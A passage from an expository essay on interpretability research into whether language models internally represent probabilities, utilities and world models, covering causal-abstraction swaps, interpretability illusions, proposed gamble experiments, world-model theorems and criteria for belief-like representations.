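| Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.85 or more |
| The midpoint between the two prices | About 0.72 |
| The two prices as a single interval | About 0.72 |

All four algorithms answer every question correctly, so Alpaca's answers alone could not show which one it was using. The swap results supported the two that check boundaries. Both can be right, since the first is a less detailed description of the second. Random rotations gave about 0.5 for these two and 0.6 for the others, so the real difference is larger than the table suggests. But the swapped variables were yes-or-no facts, and the task did not require multiplication.

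*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) traces how a language model compares two numbers. It identifies directions that represent each number and 12 neurons, in two neighbouring layers, that compare them. When those neurons were frozen, swapping the represented numbers had much less effect. A single direction in the second of these layers holds the result of the comparison and controls the answer. The model therefore combines two represented quantities into a third that drives its output. Researchers testing for expected utility would look for the same structure, but with multiplication instead of comparison.

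**Lengths and weights.** To decide whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m, a model has to scale each number by its unit, much as it would have to scale a prize by its probability. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven open models on such questions. If the numbers are r₁ and r₂ and the sizes of the units are s₁ and s₂, the correct answer depends on the sign of

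$$\log r_1-\log r_2+\log s_1-\log s_2$$

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, this margin is about −0.04 in base-10 logarithms, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. The models were accurate when the margin was large but much less accurate when it was close to zero.

Sasaki and colleagues then looked for cues that predicted how strongly one of the models, Qwen3-4B-Base, preferred each answer about metric lengths. The correct margin between the two lengths explained 69% of the variation, while two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82%. In close cases, the margin explained only 2% and the crude cues 76%. The margin varies little in close cases, which partly explains its low figure there, but if the model converted both lengths to the same unit, we would not expect its preferences to follow the crude cues so closely. Interventions on the subspaces for the number and unit differences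 also shifted the answers in the expected direction.

Sasaki and colleagues relate this to earlier evidence that models do arithmetic, including multiplication, with a "bag of heuristics". A model could judge gambles the same way, counting a higher chance and a bigger prize as separate points in a gamble's favour. Its choices would usually agree with expected utility, but would go wrong when the two cues conflict and the gambles are close in value.

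### What a successful swap can hide

A swap can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how two directions can produce this illusion. One is disconnected, meaning it correlates with the quantity but doesn't affect the output. The other is dormant, meaning it hardly varies in normal use but would affect the output if it did.

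Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while the second can affect the output but is dormant, staying at 0. The hidden state is (−1, 0) on one input and (1, 0) on another, and the experimenter swaps the component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). That component is −0.71 for the first state and 0.71 for the second, so giving the first state the second's component moves it from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The dormant coordinate, which was 0 in both original runs, is now 1, and the output changes. The diagonal therefore seems to carry the quantity, although neither coordinate normally passes it to the output.

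Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how the original experiments trained and evaluated the directions. Emneby and colleagues tried to limit the risk of illusions in Llama by copying only values that occur naturally. In the example above, however, copying the naturally occurring value of 0.71 still produces a hidden state that does not occur naturally. A further safeguard would be to check whether the whole hidden state after a swap resembles those the model normally produces.

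Another objection is that the result of an alignment search depends on which maps the search may use. It normally allows only rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the search may use any reversible map, however complicated, then any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions, including that different inputs produce different hidden states. A sufficiently flexible map can then, in effect, identify the input from the hidden state, carry out the algorithm itself and write back a hidden state that produces the required output.

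Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random weights. The models had to complete sentences like "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even though the models had learned nothing. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect fit, so the simplicity of a map may provide evidence that accuracy alone does not.

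Restricting the search to rotations avoids this problem but could miss a quantity that a model stores along a curve. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, though Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts that way. A search over rotations can also find a match by chance. When Geiger and colleagues searched untrained networks, they found nothing in small ones, but accuracy rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. The rotation for Alpaca had 16.8 million adjustable numbers.

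An untrained network is a useful control, and *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) includes one in its tests of hidden Markov states. Testing rival algorithms is just as important. Sutter and colleagues, citing *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), note that many algorithms can fit the same network. A good fit for an algorithm that multiplies the chance by the prize would be little evidence that the model multiplies them, unless an algorithm that adds points for each fitted worse.

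### Why the gamble needs two prizes

The simplest test of expected utility would offer a chance p of a prize u, otherwise nothing, and swap in a higher chance. In a model that multiplies, the swap should add more to the gamble's value when the prize is larger. Choices between such gambles can't confirm this, however, because log(pu) = log p + log u, and a larger product always has a larger logarithm:

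| Gamble | Chance × prize | log₁₀ chance + log₁₀ prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 chance of €10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 chance of €10 | 6 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 chance of €100 | 20 | 1.30 |
| 0.6 chance of €100 | 60 | 1.78 |

In a model that adds logarithms, raising the chance adds 0.48 whatever the prize. But this model ranks the gambles exactly as a model that multiplies does, so the two make the same choices before and after every swap. Measuring how strongly a model prefers each gamble doesn't distinguish the two either, unless the researcher knows how the model turns a gamble's value into a strength of preference.

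Now suppose that the gamble pays u₁ with probability p and u₂ otherwise. Its expected utility is

$$p\,u_1+(1-p)\,u_2=u_2+p\,(u_1-u_2)$$

Raising p by 0.4 changes this by 0.4 × (u₁ − u₂). The effect is proportional to the gap between the prizes, and it is negative if the second prize is larger. With a second prize of €40, swapping in a chance of 0.6 for a chance of 0.2 should have these effects:

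| First prize | Expected value before | Expected value after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €100 | €52 | €76 | +€24 |
| €50 | €42 | €46 | +€4 |
| €40 | €40 | €40 | 0 |
| €10 | €34 | €22 | −€12 |

Researchers could measure these changes by offering a guaranteed payoff as the alternative to the gamble and varying its size until the model is equally likely to choose either. If a model simply adds points for the chance of the first prize, the swap must shift its choices in the same direction in every row.

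A slightly smarter model could add points for the chance of the *better* prize instead, which would give the right direction every time. Catching it takes a choice between two gambles. Gamble X offers a 20% chance of the better prize and otherwise nothing. Gamble Y offers a 20% chance of the same prize and otherwise €20, so Y is clearly preferable. The experimenter then swaps a chance of 60% into the model's representation of X and leaves everything else alone:

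| Better prize | X before the swap | X after the swap | Y | Better choice after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €30 | €6 | €18 | €22 | Y |
| €100 | €20 | €60 | €36 | X |

The swap should change the choice when the better prize is €100 but not when it is €30. No rule that adds separate points for the chance, the better prize and the worse prize can produce this pattern. In each row, both gambles have the same better prize, so its points cancel out, and the swap must change the choice in both rows or in neither. This holds however the rule scales the points, including by logarithms. A model could compute each chance times its prize by adding logarithms, but it would have to convert the sums back before adding the results for a gamble's two prizes, which amounts to multiplying.

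The researchers would need to adjust the amounts if the model's choices imply that it doesn't value money proportionally. The model should answer with a single letter so that it can't do the multiplication in writing. The swap also has to happen before later tokens carry information about the original chance, as Gilg and colleagues' layer results suggest. If the choices then follow the table, the researchers could search for a subspace that holds the expected utility of X and try to split it into a chance and a prize, as Geiger and colleagues did with the pairs of words. If they couldn't split it, that would be evidence that the model had already combined the two.

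Searches of preprints up to November 2026 found no study that swaps a represented probability while a model chooses between gambles with one or two prizes, though one may exist elsewhere. In a related study, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), experimenters instead inserted text favouring an agent's second-choice action into its written reasoning. This changed the preferred action every time if the agent had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if it was at least 0.95. The text could have worked by changing the agent's beliefs or its values, or in some other way.

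*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers how bad a model considers different errors in medical diagnosis. It also asks the model for the probability of disease, because if that is unknown, the same choice can fit different judgments of how bad the errors are. In the test with gambles X and Y, the experimenters would instead set the probability inside the model and keep the prizes in the text fixed.

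## What the evidence says about world models

Zou and colleagues looked for representations of probability and risk partly because they expected language models to develop better "world models", from which people could extract precise probabilities. A world model involves more than multiplying probabilities by payoffs. A language model could do that for every gamble in a prompt without representing what tends to happen when a driver overtakes on a blind bend.

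The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that researchers apply it to predictors of how a system changes, to learned simulators, and to models that generate future observations and actions together. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two common uses. Some researchers mean a representation of the current state of the environment, such as the position of the pieces on a board. In reinforcement learning, the term usually means a predictor of what each action leads to.

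For questions about risk, we can define a structured world model as one in which parts of the system represent states of the world, how likely those states are, and what follows from them. These parts are related in the same way as the things they represent, and the system uses them to produce its output. Suppose we give a model a story about a gas leak, then add that the electricity is off. The represented chance of a spark should fall, which should lower the represented chance of an explosion and change the model's advice.

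A world model of this kind needn't contain any utilities. It could represent that an explosion would bring down the walls of a house without representing whether that is bad. A demolition crew and a family living in the house could use the same model, even though they would value the outcome differently.

### The case for coherent concepts

Zou and colleagues conclude that their correlation suggests "coherent internal representations of concepts". There is a good argument for this. They extracted probability, utility and risk with separate prompts and did not adjust the three directions to agree. The formula that connects them comes from decision theory, not from the data. If the directions had picked up unrelated features of the texts, such as length or formality, we would not expect the calculated risk to track the risk they read directly. Connected representations of these concepts would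 also help a model predict what people write about accidents, insurance and medicine.

This argument makes unrelated features an unlikely explanation. But "coherent" could mean that the three scores agree on ordinary examples, or that they still agree when something unusual changes one of them. The correlation is evidence only for the first, which at least three accounts of the model's internals predict.

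In the account closest to what Zou and colleagues hoped for, a language model has a world model that represents what might happen and how likely it is. The language model would separately represent how good or bad each outcome would be for someone, and derive risk from both.

Relations among words alone could also explain the shared good–bad direction. In the text people write, "risky", "likely" and "bad" vary together. The model has learned this pattern and could represent it as that direction.

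Finally, the model may have separate routines for rating danger, judging likelihood and recognising misfortune, each learned from different kinds of text. Their outputs would agree on familiar examples even if the routines were unconnected, because each is roughly accurate on those examples.

These accounts make different predictions about unusual cases:

| Test | World model with an evaluation | Relations among words | Separate routines |
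| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same 70% chance of rain threatens a wedding or saves a crop | Utility and risk change, but probability stays the same | Probability may shift with the tone of the story | No fixed pattern |
| In the story, parachute jumps never hurt anyone, but one cup of tea in ten is poisoned | Tea scores as riskier | The parachute jump still scores as riskier | Tea scores as riskier in some tasks but not in others |
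| An experimenter raises the represented chance of a fire inside the model | The stated chance, the risk rating and the decision to insure all change | Ratings of unrelated dangers change too | Only one of these outputs changes |

The small models that Yamin and colleagues studied failed something like the first test, because their stated probabilities changed when they were also told how bad errors would be. Stronger models may keep their probabilities separate from their evaluations of outcomes.

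The second test may not fully distinguish the first two accounts. A hidden state depends on the whole prompt, so the relations a model has learned among words could include the effect of phrases like "never hurt anyone". The more new combinations of words and such phrases a model handles correctly, the more closely its learned relations match the world the text describes, and the less the two accounts differ. Learning from text alone therefore doesn't rule out a world model.

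The evidence on the third test is mixed. In the risk-taking experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, vectors from a card game had almost no effect in a balloon game, as we would expect if the models used separate routines. But those vectors may have represented a number of cards instead of a probability. In the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested, a single degree of belief predicted 16 different answers. Separate routines would have to match each other very closely to produce this result, but the study didn't change anything inside the models.

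### Othello boards and taxi routes

The best-known evidence for a world model inside a network trained on sequences comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Using probes, they could still tell from its hidden states which squares were empty and which held each colour. When they edited this representation to flip a disc, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the edited board. Zou and colleagues cite this as an earlier example of changing a model's behaviour by editing its internal activity.

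Richens and colleagues warn that using interventions of this kind to establish a world model risks circular reasoning. They argue that expecting an agent to adapt consistently to such an edit already assumes that it has a causal model of its world. This seems too strict as a criticism of individual experiments. An edit can easily fail to change the output, as many of the steering experiments show, so its success is still informative. But Othello leaves out much of what matters for risk. The list of moves determines the board exactly, which leaves no uncertainty about the current state, and the network can predict legal moves without representing which positions are good.

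Accurate predictions can also come from a network with an incoherent map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. The transformers nearly always chose legal turns, but they often failed two tests of whether their maps were coherent. A network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection, and it should distinguish between routes that end at different intersections. The researchers also reconstructed maps from the transformers' output and found streets that don't exist. When they forced the transformers to take detours, many of the routes failed.

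Like the test of legal turns, the pairwise tests of probability and risk check accuracy on typical cases. A test closer to the intersection test would use two descriptions of the same situation, such as "the brakes failed on the hill" and "the car is rolling downhill and the pedal does nothing". A coherent model should give each possible consequence about the same probability after either description.

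Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on random walks through the city did better on their tests than networks trained on efficient routes. A plausible reason is that efficient routes cover only a small part of what can happen at each intersection.

### What an agent must know to reach many goals

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can reach a wide enough variety of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. In their setup, the environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. Each goal the agent receives has up to n steps. The agent's failure rate δ is how far its chance of success falls short of the best possible.

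The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose that pressing a worn button opens a door 30% of the time, and a robot has to achieve one of two things. It can step left and then press the button ten times, with the door opening at most k times. Or it can step right and then press ten times, with the door opening more than k times. The robot's first step reveals which outcome it treats as more likely:

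| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better first step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Right |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Right |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Left |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Left |

A good agent switches from right to left when k reaches 3, so an observer can estimate that the door opens about three times in ten. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

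$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, an agent that performs optimally on goals of up to 51 steps gives an estimate of that probability with an error of at most 0.10. If the probability is 0.001, the bound is about 0.006, six times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent of limited ability may not need to learn unlikely transitions. This gap is important for risk because a rare disaster can account for most of an action's expected loss.

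The theorem also requires the agent to see the complete state of its environment and be able to reach every state from every other. It doesn't apply to agents whose goals must be met immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Most gambling experiments on language models consist of single choices, so good performance in them doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

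Even when the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that it doesn't show whether the agent uses that information to plan. An Othello-style edit provides evidence of use, but only for the edited network.

**Agents that fail at some goals.** In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the requirement for success is too demanding. They consider agents that always take the same action in a given state when pursuing a given goal. If such an agent isn't optimal, then for any failure rate short of total failure, some long enough goal will make the agent exceed it. They therefore certify transitions one at a time. An agent might model the login step of a website accurately and be wrong about pages it never needs. Experiments by Richens and colleagues suggest that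 occasional failures matter less in practice. In a random environment with 20 states, they recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error from agents that failed completely at some goals.

This piecemeal approach suits language models, whose knowledge is also uneven. A model could represent the likely consequences of common illnesses well and those of rare drug interactions badly. Asking which events a model represents well is then more useful than asking whether it has a world model.

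*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. Such agents seem closer to a language model, which reads descriptions of the world and usually samples its words. But the goals in this version refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can reach a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Learning to predict text is more like this second case, because training compares predictions with words rather than with the events the words describe.

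Another paper, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), describes the theorem's class of goals as unnatural. It instead measures how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its environment when the agent maximises a single reward function. This behaviour reveals only part of the information in a full world model.

### Why one utility scale isn't enough

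The environments in Richens and colleagues' theorem have no reward function. The experimenter supplies the goals, and a perfectly general agent would pursue any of them equally well. Richens and colleagues describe the theorem as one of three related calculations, each of which works out either the environment, the goal or the agent's behaviour from the other two. Finding the world model requires already knowing the goal, so the theorem can't provide evidence that the agent has a utility function of its own.

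*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) examines when an agent's estimates of how valuable each action is determine a unique world model. Estimates for a single goal often aren't enough. In a maze, if a square's value depends only on its distance from the exit, actions that lead to different squares equally far from the exit have the same value, so an action's value doesn't determine which of those squares it leads to.

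The same problem arises with expected utility. Suppose an action can have three outcomes, which are worth 0, 5 and 10 to Anna and 0, 10 and 0 to Ben:

| Probabilities of the three outcomes | Expected utility for Anna | Expected utility for Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 5 | 5 |

Anna's expected utility is the same in every row, so it can't reveal which probabilities are right. Adding Ben's determines all three.

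Letcher and colleagues proved that in a finite world with chance events, a suitable set of as many goals as there are states is enough to recover the world model. Fewer goals sometimes work in practice. For example, four were enough for nearly perfect recovery in a small grid world with random gusts of wind. The researchers also recovered a model from an agent that had learned only to move a simulated robot arm to target positions. New policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal at reaching target speeds, so the agent's values contained information about movement that went beyond its original goals.

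Zou and colleagues calculated risk with a single utility scale, so many different sets of probabilities could have produced even a perfect match with the direct risk scores. Scoring the same consequences for people with different interests would narrow down the possible probabilities. It would also test whether the model attaches different evaluations to one set of probabilities, as in the example of rain on a wedding or a crop.

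### Conditions for a belief-like representation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four conditions for deciding whether an internal state is similar enough to a belief to be called one: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a different degree. It is accurate if it is reliably correct where we would expect the model to know the answer. It is coherent if it follows the rules of consistency and doesn't change when someone rephrases a statement without changing its meaning. It is uniform if the same decoding method works across subjects, and it meets the use condition if it plays its characteristic part in producing output. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) explains these conditions and applies them to emotion.

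The conditions work together because neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough to identify a belief. A probe trained only for accuracy may find a property that merely coincides with truth in the data, and many structures other than beliefs can satisfy rules of coherence. The dice probabilities, for example, could satisfy those rules without being beliefs.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested whether representations of the truth of statements meet all four conditions. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Training the probes on varied data gave directions that worked across domains, but coherence was only moderate. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports little exact coherence with a formal probabilistic theory of belief. These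 results may not hold for event probability, which differs from confidence that a statement is true.

Applying the conditions to event probability and to a model's own utility gives quite different results:

| Condition | Event probability | The model's own utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Good for letter sequences, moderate for dice | No independent fact to compare it with |
| Coherence | Weak evidence, because training imposed it on the dice probabilities | Larger models value lotteries roughly as expected utility requires |
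| Uniformity | One direction ranks varied everyday events, but GPT-3.5 wrote all the texts | Gemma's preference vector works on new topics |
| Use | Shown for letter sequences, but not for events described in words | Steering controls Gemma's choices but barely affects Qwen's |

The clearest difference between probability and utility is that probabilities can be accurate or inaccurate. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.9 on days when it rains half the time, the model is wrong. Zare argues that emotion has no direct equivalent of accuracy, only appropriateness, and the same seems true of a model's own utility. If a model prefers writing poems to solving equations, no further fact makes this preference correct. A probe can be right or wrong about what the model prefers, but this tests the probe and not the preference. A model can, however, be wrong about utility for a person in a story,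 such as whether someone enjoyed a party.

Coherence is easier to define for utility than for emotion. Zare finds it unclear what it would mean for emotions to be consistent, since one emotion doesn't logically imply another. Decision theory has rules for utility, such as avoiding cycles of preference and valuing lotteries by their expected utility.

The evidence that models use their representations is stronger for utility, but incomplete. Zare notes that changing a model's output by steering an emotion does not show that the emotion plays its full role, which includes coordinated effects on attention and memory. Utility likewise has a characteristic role, which is to be weighed against probability, and the experiments with Gemma's preference vector did not test whether the model does this.

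### When good prediction is enough

Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside models partly because the usual ways of measuring beliefs depend on rewards. Betting €10 on rain gives a person a reason to bet honestly, but this doesn't work for a language model because it can't receive the money. This objection has turned out to be less serious than it seemed, because the strongest models' hypothetical bets in Smolin and Wilder's study agreed well with their other answers.

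On the interpretationist view, behaviour can be enough for a system to have beliefs and desires. Smolin and Wilder cite Goldstein and Lederman's (2025) version, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Other philosophers also consider internal states. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, examines both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

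The word "rational" is essential to the interpretationist view. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can explain any behaviour, so attributing them is useful only with some standard of how a rational agent would behave. Richens and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent that acts at random. A theorist may be able to assign it a world model and a utility function that fit its behaviour, even though the agent needed neither.

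By the interpretationist standard, the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study have beliefs about the probabilities they were asked to judge. This doesn't settle whether they have the same kind of utility, because the study stated the payoffs in most of its decisions. Knowing the payoffs is what allows a researcher to infer a belief from a choice. Without them, the same decision to screen a patient could come from different combinations of belief and utility:

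| Probability of disease | Cost of a missed case, relative to a needless test | Expected cost of not screening ÷ expected cost of screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 2 | 0.80 ÷ 0.60 = 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 |

To attribute a utility to the model itself, researchers need to fix the probabilities instead of the payoffs. Mazeika and colleagues' lottery experiment came close to doing this. An interpretationist could count its results as evidence that the larger models have preferences, although framing and option-order effects weaken the case in many models.

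It may also matter which system has the preferences. Smolin and Wilder ask whether beliefs belong to the underlying model, to a single conversation or to a persona. Gilg and colleagues found that an evil persona's choices implied very different utilities from those of the default assistant. The two personas could still agree that a gas leak has a 20% chance of causing an explosion but disagree about whether an explosion would be bad. Measuring probabilities and utilities under each persona would show whether a model's probabilities stay the same when its utilities change.
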